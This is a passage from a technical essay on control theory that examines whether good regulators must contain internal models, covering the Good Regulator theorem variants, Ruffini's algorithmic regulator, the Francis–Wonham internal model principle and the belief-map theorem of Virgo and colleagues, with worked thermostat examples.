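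Even a minimal summary need not look like a probability. The caretaker could leave a red card after A and a blue one after B. The red card alone would not reveal that it stood for 60%, since the same two cards would serve in a town where the two data sets implied 40% and 90%. Recovering the probabilities requires both the cards and the colleague's responses to them. If the colleague, on seeing a red card, would move the concert at any price below 60 and leave it in the park at any price above, the red card would have to stand for 60%. The model is therefore in the regulator as a whole, and it may not be readable from the stored part alone.

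The theorem also requires exact optimality. Suppose A and B are equally common and a concert takes place once in a hundred days. A caretaker who leaves the same note after A and B loses an average of 2.5 per concert day, or 0.025 per day overall, so a regulator that only has to do nearly as well as possible could ignore the difference between them.

### Does a thermostat meet the conditions?

The model arises when the regulator must make a summary before it knows its task and the range of possible tasks is wide. An ordinary thermostat meets neither condition. Its target is already set when the temperature reading arrives, and it acts on the reading at once, so it has nothing to summarize. The occupant can set the dial to 18 °C one week and 22 °C the next, but the thermostat still receives the dial setting and the reading at the same time, so the rule "heat if the reading is below the dial"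 needs no memory.

A thermostat with an integrator comes closer, since its running total summarizes past errors. Once the room has settled at 20 °C on a freezing day, the total holds the valve at 2. If the occupant then turns the dial to 22 °C, the quickest response in the idealized room is to open the valve to 4 for one hour and then hold it at 2.2. The integrator instead adjusts the valve gradually as new errors accumulate. It reaches 22 °C if the loop settles, but not by the best route, so the theorem does not apply to it.

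Neural networks fit the set-up more naturally. The training data come first, the trained weights serve as the summary, and the inputs the network must handle arrive later. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most network architectures if someone first worked out which part of each network corresponded to which part of the theorem. But real networks are not exactly optimal, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the weights contain as little information as possible.

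### Low entropy with imperfect knowledge

Wentworth was unsure whether his result for partial data would hold for a regulator that minimizes entropy. The earlier system with *Z* = (*S* + *R*) mod 4 shows the difficulty if the regulator can tell only whether *S* is even or odd. The outcomes in each case then have an entropy of 1 bit, whatever the regulator does. But the entropy of all the outcomes together is 2 bits if the even case produces 0 and 2 and the odd case produces 1 and 3, and 1 bit if both cases produce 0 and 2. The best action after "odd" therefore depends on the action after "even", so one can't optimize the two separately.

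Harwood solved this problem in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which also allows chance to affect the outcome after the state and the action are fixed. Suppose that after some observation a regulator takes action *r*₁ with probability *q* and action *r*₂ otherwise. Let *A* be the distribution of outcomes, over all observations, if it always took *r*₁ in that one situation, and let *B* be the distribution if it always took *r*₂ there. The actual distribution is the mixture *qA* + (1 − *q*)*B*. Mixing cannot lower the average entropy:

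*H*(*qA* + (1 − *q*)*B*) ≥ *q H*(*A*) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*B*),

with equality only if *A* and *B* are the same or *q* is 0 or 1. If they differ, always taking one of the two actions gives a lower entropy than tossing the coin. An optimal regulator can thus randomize only between actions that leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

This replaces the 1970 lemma. It also covers the coin-tossing regulator that was a counterexample to that lemma, because actions 0 and 2 each give outcomes 0 and 2 equally often over the two even states.

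As before, ruling out unnecessary randomness leaves one fixed action for each observation. A similar argument about mixtures shows that two observations with the same posterior can share one action. Harwood's regulator is therefore equivalent to one that computes the posterior and acts on it. Wentworth proved the same result for partial data before he introduced the delay.

The conclusion is much weaker than that of the Gooder Regulator theorem, because Harwood's regulator never has to store anything for a later task. He points out that a good regulator in his sense may give the same output for every input. He also cautions that "posterior" here means only a conditional probability, so the regulator need not have beliefs or update them.

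A commenter on the post objected that the theorem does not cover a room thermostat, which regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical system that it does cover. Harwood replied that the set-up was a toy model, probably useless for most practical control engineering. He had wanted to settle the question Wentworth left open, and saw reducing entropy as one component of achieving a goal.

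### Program length in place of probability

All these versions need a probability for each state of the system. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces probability with program length so that the theorem can apply to a single run of a single machine.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K* of a record is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print ten thousand temperature readings that are all 20, but a program that prints the results of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the record itself. No general procedure can compute *K* exactly, but ordinary file compression gives an upper limit.

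Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The world produces a record *x* when the regulator is on and a record *y* when the regulator's output is set to zero. Δ = *K*(*y*) − *K*(*x*) is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the record's shortest description. Ruffini calls the regulator good if Δ is positive.

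A regulator contains a model of its world, in his sense, if knowing the regulator's program would shorten the shortest description of the world. The number of bits saved is

*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program for both together. This definition is broad. An on/off thermostat tuned to its room has a model because its settings reflect facts such as the room's thermal inertia. A controller whose memory contained a photograph of the room would also share information with the room, even if the photograph had no effect on the heating.

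The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record *x*:

*P*(*W*, *R* | *x*) ≤ *C* × 2^*M* × 2^−Δ,

where *C* is a constant. If the regulator simplifies the record by 100 bits and shares nothing with the world, the limit is about 2^−100. Each shared bit doubles it. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that world and regulator share little information.

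"Unlikely" here depends on the prior probabilities that Ruffini assigns to programs before anyone observes a record. He gives each program a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each additional bit halves it. This prior formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. It does not measure how often different regulators occur in factories or in nature. An engineer who builds a thermostat, for example, does not choose its program at random.

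With this prior, the probability of a pair that produces the record is about 2^(*K*(*x*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)). The world program can produce the unregulated record on its own, so *K*(*W*) is at least about *K*(*y*). Substituting this and the definition of *M* gives an upper limit of 2^(*M* − Δ − *K*(*R*)), apart from the constant. Ruffini drops *K*(*R*), the length of the regulator's program, because this can only raise the limit and he wants to focus on *M* and Δ.

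The omission matters, because a regulator cannot share more bits with the world than its own program contains. Apart from small corrections, *M* is at most *K*(*R*), so the full limit never rises above about 2^−Δ, however much the two programs share. For example, take a room whose temperature follows the weather when its shutters are open and stays constant when they are closed. A regulator that always outputs "closed" might need a program of 10 bits, and it could simplify the temperature record by 1,000 bits while sharing nothing with the world. Compare it with a regulator whose 1,000-bit program consists entirely of information about the world:

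| Regulator | *K*(*R*) | *M* | Limit without *K*(*R*) | Limit with *K*(*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "closed" | 10 | 0 | 2^−1000 | 2^−1010 |
| 1,000 bits about the world | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2^−1000 |

The published limit makes the second regulator look far more likely. With *K*(*R*) included, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 2^10, which reflects only the length of the first regulator's description. Both limits are tiny because any world with such a complicated unregulated record needs a long program, whatever its regulator contains. Ruffini's inequality is correct, but it does not show that a large gap requires a large model.

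A weaker claim still holds. If the lengths of the two programs are fixed separately, each bit they share doubles the probability of the pair. Ruffini also warns that a simple record doesn't prove that the programs share much, because a simple world and a simple regulator could also produce one.

The peer-reviewed version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), keeps the theorems and acknowledges that they provide no method for designing a controller. In practice, one has to replace *K* with the output size of a compression program. That size is only an upper limit on *K* for each record, so the estimated gap can be too large or too small. Simplicity has the same weakness as low entropy, because a temperature that swings regularly between 5 and 35 °C has a shorter description than one that wavers unpredictably within a degree of 20 °C.

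### Does the result imply a planner?

Ruffini also claims in his abstract that the mathematics "implicates a planner". He bases this on a further theorem that the universal probability of the regulated record is about 2^Δ times that of the unregulated one. From this he infers that the regulator behaves as if it were minimizing the record's complexity.

However, the theorem compares only two records, so a regulator can satisfy its condition without looking much like a minimizer. For example, a regulator that reduces the complexity from 1,000 bits to 900 qualifies even if another available regulator would have reduced the complexity to 10.

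The planner exists by definition. Any deterministic regulator responds to a given history of signals with a fixed action, and Ruffini calls this function from histories to actions the "policy/planner". He writes that its existence is "tautological for any deterministic" regulator, and that he isn't claiming that the regulator solves an optimization problem or contains a separate planning part. By this standard, a thermostat that switches on below 20 °C has a planner, even though it doesn't compare alternatives.

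Ruffini nevertheless concludes that a regulator that shares information with its world probably "uses a model" of it. Sharing information does not establish use, as the controller with the photograph shows. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, builds on the theorem. It defines an agent as a system with a modelling engine, an objective and a planning engine, and intends the definition to cover both language models and cells that swim towards food. It keeps the qualification that a regulator can be read "as-if" it acted through a planner, but every deterministic regulator can be read this way, so the reading can't distinguish those that plan from those that do not.

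### Models of states and models of actions

Ruffini's *M* measures the amount of shared information, whatever that information is about. He divides it into information about the plant and information about outside influences, and either could make *M* positive on its own. A few shared bits, such as the fact that heating raises the temperature, are far from enough to predict the next state for every action.

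Wentworth's summary is specifically about the state *S*. In the rain example, the note preserves the chance of rain but omits the price of the hall and the fact that a roof keeps an audience dry. The colleague's best choices depend on these facts, but the proof takes them as given and does not require the regulator to store them in any particular form.

The state can, however, include unknown facts about how the system responds to actions. Suppose the data are a month of records from a heated room, and *S* is the room's rate of heat loss and its radiator's strength. If the only task is to hold 20 °C by adjusting the valve to the outdoor temperature, the best rule depends, as before, only on the ratio of heat loss to radiator strength, so the summary can be the same for the original room and the draughty one.

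If the regulator must also handle the earlier task, the occupant's six-hour absence on a freezing day, its summary has to distinguish the two rooms. In both, the valve should stay shut for four hours, but the original room then needs settings of 5 and 5, while the draughty one needs 3 and 5. With enough tasks of this kind, the summary has to preserve heat loss and radiator strength separately, whereas a regulator that only has to hold one temperature needs just the ratio of these two quantities. Someone who could decode the fuller summary and knew the form of the room's equation could predict the effect of any valve setting, so the regulator would contain a transition model. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents also relies on a variety of goals.

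## The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham

The internal model principle is about ordinary error feedback, which neither the 1970 theorem nor its repaired versions cover. A plant simple enough to solve by hand shows most of the idea.

### A plant with one variable

Let *x* be the gap between an outcome, such as a room's temperature, and its target. The controller has to bring *x* to 0. The plant obeys

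*dx/dt* = −*x* + *u* + *d*,

where *dx/dt* is the rate of change of *x*, *u* is the control and *d* is the disturbance. Suppose *d* is always 5. Without any control, *x* settles at 5, where the right-hand side is zero.

As in the heated room, proportional control falls short of the target. With a gain of 9, *u* = −9*x* and the equation becomes *dx/dt* = −10*x* + 5, so *x* settles at 0.5. A gain of 99 would leave an error of 0.05.

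An integrator again removes the error. Let *z* be its running total, so that *dz/dt* = *x*, and let *u* = −9*x* − 9*z*. Once *x* has settled at 0, the plant's equation reduces to 0 = −9*z* + 5, so the integral term −9*z* must have settled at −5, which exactly cancels the disturbance. To check that the loop does settle, differentiate the plant's equation. The constant *d* drops out, which leaves

*d*²*x/dt*² + 10 *dx/dt* + 9*x* = 0.

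This is the equation of a weight on a spring in thick oil. From any starting point, *x* fades to 0.

Engineers rarely know a plant exactly, so it matters what happens when its numbers change. Let the plant be *dx/dt* = −*ax* + *bu* + *d*. In a room, *a* is the rate of heat loss and *b* the strength of the radiator. The same controller now gives

*d*²*x/dt*² + (*a* + 9*b*) *dx/dt* + 9*bx* = 0,

and the error fades to 0 whenever *b* and *a* + 9*b* are both positive. It does so for *a* = 2, and even for *a* = −5, a plant that would run away from its target if left alone. The integral term settles at −5/*b*, whatever the value of *a*.

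An engineer who knew the disturbance was 5 could have installed a fixed term of −5 instead of the integrator, but that works only while *b* is exactly 1. If *b* rises to 1.1, *x* settles at about −0.05, whereas an integrator would readjust.

Now replace the constant disturbance with sin(*t*), a steady oscillation. The controller with the integrator leaves an error that oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.08. To cancel the disturbance completely, it would have to put out −sin(*t*) while *x* stayed at 0, but an integrator whose input is 0 can only hold a constant value. An oscillator can do better. Add two numbers, *p* and *q*, to the controller, with

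*dp/dt* = *q* + *x* and *dq/dt* = −*p*,

and add the term −9*p* to the control. When *x* is 0, these two numbers keep oscillating at the frequency of the disturbance. The loop settles with *p* = sin(*t*)/9, so the new term is −sin(*t*) and the error is 0.

| Control | Error left by *d* = 5 | Amplitude left by sin(*t*) | Amplitude left by sin(2*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
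| With integrator | 0 | 0.078 | 0.097 |
| With integrator and oscillator | 0 | 0 | 0.076 |

Each added component removes the signals that it can generate by itself and does little about the others. A formula makes this precise. With the integrator alone, a disturbance of frequency ω and amplitude 1 leaves an error of amplitude

ω / √((9 − ω²)² + 100ω²),

which is zero only at ω = 0, the frequency of a constant. The oscillator brings a factor (1 − ω²) into the numerator, so the error also vanishes at ω = 1. If the true frequency is 1.1, an error of about 0.018 remains. The controller therefore tolerates large mistakes about the plant's coefficients, but it needs the disturbance's frequency exactly.

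### Why the signal must be inside

The same reasoning covers any linear controller that receives only the error. Such a controller has some internal state *z*, which may consist of many numbers, and obeys

*dz/dt* = *Fz* + *Gx*, *u* = *Hz* + *Kx*,

where *F*, *G*, *H* and *K* are fixed coefficients. If regulation is perfect, *x* stays at 0 and the terms with *x* vanish. What remains is *dz/dt* = *Fz* and *u* = *Hz*. The plant, meanwhile, stays on target only if *u* equals −*d* at every moment. So the controller, with no input at all, must keep generating the disturbance with its sign reversed. It can do this only if *F* allows the same kind of motion as the exosystem. Proportional control has no internal state, so it generates nothing when the error is 0.

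This argument doesn't apply to feedforward control, which could measure the disturbance and set *u* = −*d*. But a small change in *b* would bring back an error, as it would with the fixed term of −5.

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, therefore asked what a controller must contain to keep the loop stable and the error at zero even after small changes in the system's parameters. They call this property structural stability; later writers usually say "robustness". Their plants may have many inputs and outputs and are linear, meaning that the effects of several inputs add up. They proved that structural stability requires the controller to have feedback of the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop to contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics of the disturbance and reference signals.

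The word "reduplicated" matters when there is more than one error to remove. Take two identical rooms, each with its own thermometer and radiator, and a constant disturbance of 5 in both. A single integrator could send −5 to both radiators. But if the second radiator becomes 10% stronger, it needs about −4.55 while the first still needs −5, and one running total that feeds both in fixed proportions cannot supply both values. Each room needs its own integrator, although a single number describes the disturbance. The controller in *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) follows this rule, with one copy of the exosystem for each error. The exosystem generates signals that are polynomials in time. For a disturbance that grows steadily, such as *d* = *t*, one integrator leaves a constant error, which is 1/9 in the worked plant, and a second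 integrator removes it.

The copy can be in different coordinates from the original. For example, the integrator in the worked plant holds 5/9 when the disturbance is 5. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (2025) extends the principle to controllers that steer a plant towards the solution of a time-varying optimization problem. Exact tracking again requires an internal state that copies the disturbance signal, possibly in different coordinates.

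Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, later defined a controller as robust if it removes the error for every plant that it stabilizes. A stabilizing controller is robust if and only if it contains all the unstable dynamics of the signal generator. "Unstable" here means anything that does not die out by itself, including constants and steady oscillations. A cold spell that fades needs no internal model, because in a stable loop its effect fades too. Laakkonen's proof of necessity uses only reference signals, so a controller that must follow a changing target needs the internal model even if nothing disturbs the plant. If there are only disturbances, the condition can be stricter than necessary.

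*The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) explains that designers can split the problem in two, building a model of the exosystem's dynamics into the controller and treating the stability of the closed loop as a separate task. The second task requires some knowledge of the plant. In the worked example, stability requires *b* and *a* + 9*b* to be positive, so the designer has to know that the control pushes *x* in the expected direction, but needs only a rough idea of its strength. The plant must also be able to pass the signal on. If a fan's cooling effect always wore off within minutes, no controller could use it to offset a wall that stays warm.

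### Wonham's version with sets and functions

The linear result depends on equations of a special form. Wonham restated the principle using only sets and functions, so that it could apply to any machine that moves step by step from one state to the next.

An invented building illustrates this version. The building needs 3 units of heat at night, 2 in the morning, 1 at noon and 2 in the evening, and these four parts of the day repeat in a fixed cycle. Its controller is a counter with the same four positions, each of which supplies the matching amount of heat. The counter's only input is whether the heat was right. If it was, the counter moves on one position, and if not, it stays where it is for one step.

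The counter may start in the wrong position. If it stands at "morning" when it is evening, the heat happens to be right, so the counter moves on to "noon" while the day moves on to night. The heat is now wrong, so the counter stays at "noon" until noon arrives. Then the heat is right again, and from then on the counter keeps pace with the day. Any other starting position leads to the same result.

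Wonham's theorem has four assumptions, and this building meets all of them. Internal stability means that the whole system (exosystem, controller and plant) always ends up in a set of settled states, with exactly one for each state of the exosystem. The building has four settled states, in which the counter agrees with the time of day. Perfect regulation means that the error is zero in all the settled states. Error feedback means that, as long as the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Detectability means that, while regulation is perfect, someone watching only the controller could work out the state of the exosystem.

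Three conclusions follow:

1. On target, the controller runs by a fixed rule of its own.
2. This rule keeps step with the exosystem. Moving the day forward and then reading the matching counter position gives the same result as reading the position first and then moving the counter forward.
3. Different states of the exosystem go with different states of the controller, so the copy is faithful.

The first two conclusions follow almost directly from error feedback. For the third, suppose that two different settled states had the same controller state. When the error is zero, the controller's current state determines its later states, so it would go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases. Observing the controller would then not be enough to tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability.

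This result depends heavily on detectability. If thick walls made the building need 2 units of heat all day, a controller that always supplied 2 units would regulate perfectly without a counter. But one could not tell the time from the controller, so detectability would fail. Wonham notes that one can drop this assumption by replacing the exosystem with the part of it that the controller can observe. In the thick-walled building, that part has only one state, so the controller's "model" also has one state and carries no information, as with the constant regulator of the 1970 theorem.

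The theorem just described assumes error feedback. Wonham also gives a robust version in which error feedback is a conclusion, as it was in 1975. He lets the parameters of the exosystem, the plant and the controller vary, and assumes that regulation stays perfect throughout. For a given starting state of the exosystem, the controller's next state must then be the same however the parameters of the exosystem and the plant vary. He further assumes that these variations can put the exosystem and the plant into any of their states. Wonham calls this assumption crucial, and it is much stronger than the linear theorem's small changes in parameters. It follows that the controller's next state cannot depend on the state of the exosystem or the plant, only on the controller's own state.

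### An audit of the assumptions

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions of Wonham and Hepburn's abstract version of the principle. It first separates the definition of a model from the conditions under which a controller has one.

For systems without inputs, their definition is short. A system *M* is a model of a system *X* if there is a function μ from the states of *X* onto the states of *M* such that

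μ(next state of *x*) = next state of μ(*x*).

"Onto" means that every state of *M* corresponds to at least one state of *X*. Several states of *X* may correspond to the same state of *M*, so a model can leave out detail. For example, a switch that flips at every step is a model of the four-part day, with one position for night and noon and the other for morning and evening.

The definition also admits what Baltieri and colleagues call a *trivial model*. This is the case in which the state of *X* splits into two parts, *m* and *f*, that never affect each other:

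next state of (*m*, *f*) = (next state of *m*, next state of *f*).

The first part is then a model of the whole, but knowing the first part does not help to work out the second. A clock in an unheated room is a trivial model of the clock and room together. A controller with only one state is also a trivial model of any system it belongs to.

With this definition, Baltieri and colleagues prove a first version of the principle from three assumptions. The environment must run without any influence from the plant or the controller. The whole system must end up on target and stay there. Once it is on target, the controller must run on its own. They conclude that the settled controller is a model of the entire settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is short, because the function μ just picks the controller's state out of the state of the whole system, and it does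 not rule out a trivial model.

The assumption that the controller runs unaided excludes many real controllers. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of error feedback in the presence of noise, where the target includes a margin for error. Suppose a room counts as on target between 19 and 21 °C and draughts come and go at random. To stay within these limits, the controller must react to the draughts while the room is still on target, so it does not run unaided and the theorem does not apply.

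An ordinary on/off thermostat fails the same assumption. It switches on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so the room's temperature determines when it switches, even though the room is on target throughout. It also falls short under the classical principle, which demands an error of exactly zero. Ruffini points out that the room's temperature keeps cycling within a band, and that the thermostat lacks the integrator it would need to hold the temperature exactly constant.

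A tolerance margin changes the worked plant's requirements as well. If errors of up to 0.6 are acceptable, proportional control with a gain of 9 is enough, since it leaves an error of 0.5 and needs no internal state. A narrower margin requires a higher gain, but still no model. The signal model becomes necessary when the error must be exactly zero. A controller that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions may still contain a model. For example, if random noise disturbs the worked plant, the controller still contains an integrator, even though the integrator keeps reacting to the noise and never runs on its own.

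Baltieri and colleagues need a fourth assumption to reach the usual conclusion that the controller models the environment rather than the whole system. They assume that the settled states of the whole system match those of the environment one to one. Wonham's version includes this requirement as part of internal stability. Baltieri and colleagues consider the assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice.

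Their doubt is reasonable for machines in general, and the assumption fails even for two radiators in one room. Suppose each radiator has its own integrator and both respond to the same thermometer. The two running totals rise and fall together, so the difference between them never changes. If the room needs a total correction of −5, the radiators might contribute −2 and −3 or −4 and −1, depending on how they started. The sum of the totals still cancels the disturbance, but one state of the environment is compatible with many settled states of the whole system, so the environment alone does not determine the controller's state.

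The fourth assumption is much easier to defend for a stable linear loop, the setting where the principle began. The effects of the starting conditions fade in such a loop, so the state of the exosystem eventually determines everything else. This argument does not apply to the two radiators, because the difference between their totals never fades. The assumption becomes doubtful when the theorem has to cover arbitrary systems.

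The audit also clarifies the words "internal" and "model" in the principle's name. Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a function between two systems, which a designer or analyst specifies from outside, so "internal" does not refer to a part that somebody could find by opening the controller. The model also doesn't have to represent something real. Baltieri and colleagues quote Wonham's description of the environment as a "convenient fiction", a way for a designer to specify which disturbances the controller should remove. The oscillator in the worked plant would cancel sin(*t*) whether it came from the weather or from a faulty pump, so it models a class of signals, whatever their source. Baltieri and colleagues also show that an analyst can read any such model as a form of Bayesian reasoning.

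### Nonlinear plants

In a linear plant, a disturbance of one frequency requires a control signal of the same frequency, however the plant's coefficients change, so the oscillator in the worked plant keeps working when *a* and *b* drift. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) explains that in nonlinear systems, by contrast, the signals that the controller must reproduce depend on both the exosystem and the plant.

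Suppose that the exosystem still produces sin(*t*) but the worked plant responds to its cube. Since

sin³(*t*) = ¾ sin(*t*) − ¼ sin(3*t*),

the controller must now cancel two frequencies, although the exosystem has only one. The oscillator removes the first and leaves an error of about 0.02 at the second. A designer who wants to remove that too must add an oscillator of frequency 3, and the reason for adding it lies in the plant. The exosystem's own equations give no hint of it.

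Constants are an exception, because any function of a constant is another constant. Bin and colleagues confirm that integral control still removes the error for small constant disturbances after small changes to a nonlinear plant, provided the rest of the controller makes the loop stable. This helps explain why integral control works so widely, in both industrial controllers and some bacteria.

For other signals, the exact result can fail. Bin and colleagues consider any small, continuous change to a plant. Such a change can add many new frequencies at once. They construct a problem for which no smooth controller with a finite number of internal variables can keep the error at exactly zero under all such changes. They conclude that designers who need robustness in this setting should aim for a small error.

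Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) give such a design in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation*. Their controller must generate a control signal consisting of several oscillations with unknown frequencies, amplitudes and phases, and it doesn't estimate the frequencies one by one. The error goes to zero if the designer allows for at least as many oscillations as the signal contains. With too few, an error remains, but raising one of the controller's gains makes it as small as desired.

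Their equations also show how much of a nonlinear plant the controller has to reflect. They write the plant's error equation as

*de/dt* = *q* + *bu*,

where *e* is the error and *q* and *b* can depend on the state of the exosystem and on the rest of the plant. The control that holds the error at zero is then *u* = −*q*/*b*, with both quantities evaluated on target. The internal model has to generate this signal. It therefore reflects some facts about the plant, but only through their ratio, and only in states where the error is already zero. If *q* and *b* both doubled, the required signal would be the same, yet any other control would have a different effect on the error.

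### A model with no place for actions

With a constant disturbance of 5, the worked controller, with its gains of 9 and 9, brings the error to 0 both in plant A, where *a* and *b* are 1, and in plant B, where *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. But if somebody disconnects the controller and holds the control at −4 under the same disturbance, *x* settles at 1 in plant A and at −1 in plant B. Nobody could infer this difference from the controller's design, which is the same in both cases.

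The running total does not supply it either. The integral term settles at −5 in plant A and at −2.5 in plant B, so it carries some information. But a term of −2.5 could result from a disturbance of 5 with *b* = 2 or a disturbance of 2.5 with *b* = 1, and it gives no information about *a*.

More internal variables would not solve the problem, because the principle requires the controller to copy the exosystem, which by definition runs by itself, with no input from the controller. Even a perfect copy has only one possible future from each state and lacks the input for alternative actions that a transition model needs. Ruffini points out that the principle requires a copy of the exosystem but no model of the plant beyond what it takes to make the loop stable.

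Wonham's note begins by quoting a more ambitious idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an internal model of reality lets the mind predict events before they happen, which saves time, expense and even life. The building's counter does predict, since it is ready for the night before it comes. But Craik's examples of savings depend on trying out an action in the mind before taking it, which the counter cannot do. Wonham concludes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence", and that learning and real problem-solving remain open questions.

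Some controllers also contain a model of the plant. According to Ruffini, predictive thermostats often combine an explicit model of the room with the appropriate signal model. Designers add the room model so that the thermostat can predict the room's temperature, but exact regulation alone does not require it.

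## Theorems that let an observer supply the model

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes a regulator with a complete view of the system, and the internal model principle assumes a controller that runs without outside input once it is on target. An on/off thermostat in changing weather meets neither condition. At the Artificial Life Conference in October 2025, Virgo and colleagues presented a theorem that covers any regulator that keeps a system within limits, however little of the system it can sense. The theorem needs few assumptions because it uses a different notion of model, in which an outside observer assigns beliefs about the environment to the regulator's internal states. It guarantees that the observer can do this consistently.

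### Two coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that run in discrete steps. The agent has a set of internal states *X*, and the environment has a set of states *Y*. In each step, a rule *r* gives the agent's action from its present state. A rule *e* then gives the environment's next state and a sensor reading from the environment's present state and that action. A rule *u* gives the agent's next state from its present state and that reading.

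A thermostat with two states, On and Off, can serve as the agent. The room can be at any whole-degree temperature from 17 to 23 °C. In each step it warms by one degree if the thermostat is On (up to 23) and cools by one degree if it is Off (down to 17). The sensor then reports "cold" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C and "warm" at 21 °C or above. A cold reading puts the thermostat in state On, a warm reading puts it in state Off, and a middle reading leaves its state unchanged.

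The observer now chooses a *good set* *G* of joint states of agent and environment that count as acceptable. For the thermostat, *G* contains every joint state with a temperature from 18 to 22 °C. Because *G* consists of joint states, it can also restrict the agent itself, as when an animal has to keep its body temperature within limits.

A system can start inside the good set and still leave it. If the room is at 18 °C and the thermostat is Off, the next temperature is 17 °C. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set* *R* as a non-empty set of joint states, all of them in *G*, from which the system never leaves *R*. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. The thermostat has one, because it can run through this cycle forever:

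(On, 19) → (On, 20) → (Off, 21) → (Off, 20) → (On, 19).

These four joint states are the smallest regulating set. The largest contains eight, which are all the joint states in *G* except (Off, 18) and (On, 22). Under this definition, a regulator needs to succeed from only one starting state, whereas the internal model principle requires the system to end up on target wherever it starts.

### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

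A *belief map* ψ assigns to each agent state *x* a set of environment states, ψ(*x*), which the observer takes the agent to consider possible. Virgo and colleagues use plain sets here, without probabilities. The beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 °C and heats it for one step can conclude that it is now at 20 or 21 °C, and a middle reading then rules out 21. In general, a reasoner with beliefs *B* who takes action *a* and receives reading *s* can narrow the new state down to

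update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*y*′ : (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *a*) for some *y* in *B*}.

The reasoner may also forget. The new belief set can be larger than this one, but it must include all of it. A belief map is consistent if, for every agent state *x* and reading *s*,

update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

For the thermostat, the smallest regulating set gives ψ(On) = {19, 20} and ψ(Off) = {20, 21}. Each reading then has these effects:

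| State and beliefs | Reading | What a careful reasoner could conclude | Next state and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, {19, 20} | middle | {20} | On, {19, 20} |
| On, {19, 20} | warm | {21} | Off, {20, 21} |
| On, {19, 20} | cold | impossible | On, {19, 20} |
| Off, {20, 21} | middle | {20} | Off, {20, 21} |
| Off, {20, 21} | cold | {19} | On, {19, 20} |
| Off, {20, 21} | warm | impossible | Off, {20, 21} |

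In every row, the set in the third column is a subset of the set in the last, so the map is consistent. The thermostat has to lose information because it has only two states, and neither can represent "exactly 20". After an impossible reading, the third column is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so any beliefs would be acceptable.

### The proof

To find the belief sets, the observer collects, for each agent state *x*, every environment state *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. The main step of the proof is that the system never leaves *R* exactly when these belief sets are consistent:

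1. The system never leaves *R* if, for every (*x*, *y*) in *R*, the next joint state (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y*′) is also in *R*, where (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *r*(*x*)).
2. By construction, "(*x*, *y*) is in *R*" means the same as "*y* is in ψ(*x*)". The condition therefore becomes: for every *y* in ψ(*x*), the next environment state *y*′ is in ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)).
3. For a given *x* and *s*, the environment states *y*′ that can follow ψ(*x*) with reading *s* make up the set update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*). The condition requires this whole set to lie in ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)), which is the definition of a consistent belief map.

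The goal translates in the same way. Let φ(*x*) be the set of environment states acceptable when the agent is in state *x*. Then *R* lies inside *G* exactly when ψ(*x*) lies inside φ(*x*) for every *x*, which means the agent, as interpreted, always believes its goal is satisfied. *R* is non-empty exactly when at least one belief set is non-empty.

An agent regulates its environment if and only if an observer can interpret it as holding consistent beliefs about that environment under which its goal is always met. These two conditions are the same fact in different notation, and Virgo and colleagues describe the two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

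### How much of the model the agent fixes

The attributed model is the environment's rule *e*, a transition model. Neither the 1970 theorem nor the internal model principle yields a conclusion of that form. But the observer must already know *e* to work out the belief sets.

The thermostat itself determines very little of the room's rule, which has 14 entries, one for each of seven temperatures with the heater on or off. The consistency condition for the smallest regulating set uses only four of them, those for heating at 19 and 20 °C and for not heating at 20 and 21 °C. An observer could change the other ten, for example by supposing that heating a room at 21 °C cools it, and the same belief sets would still be consistent. Nobody could therefore extract the room's transition model from the thermostat, even if they knew the belief sets.

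The theorem doesn't involve a choice among actions either. The 2025 definition requires only that the action the agent takes keeps the goal satisfied. An earlier version of the idea, in Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), came closer to involving one, because it required an agent's actions to be optimal given the beliefs an observer attributes to it. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment.)

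### The doorstop and the detective

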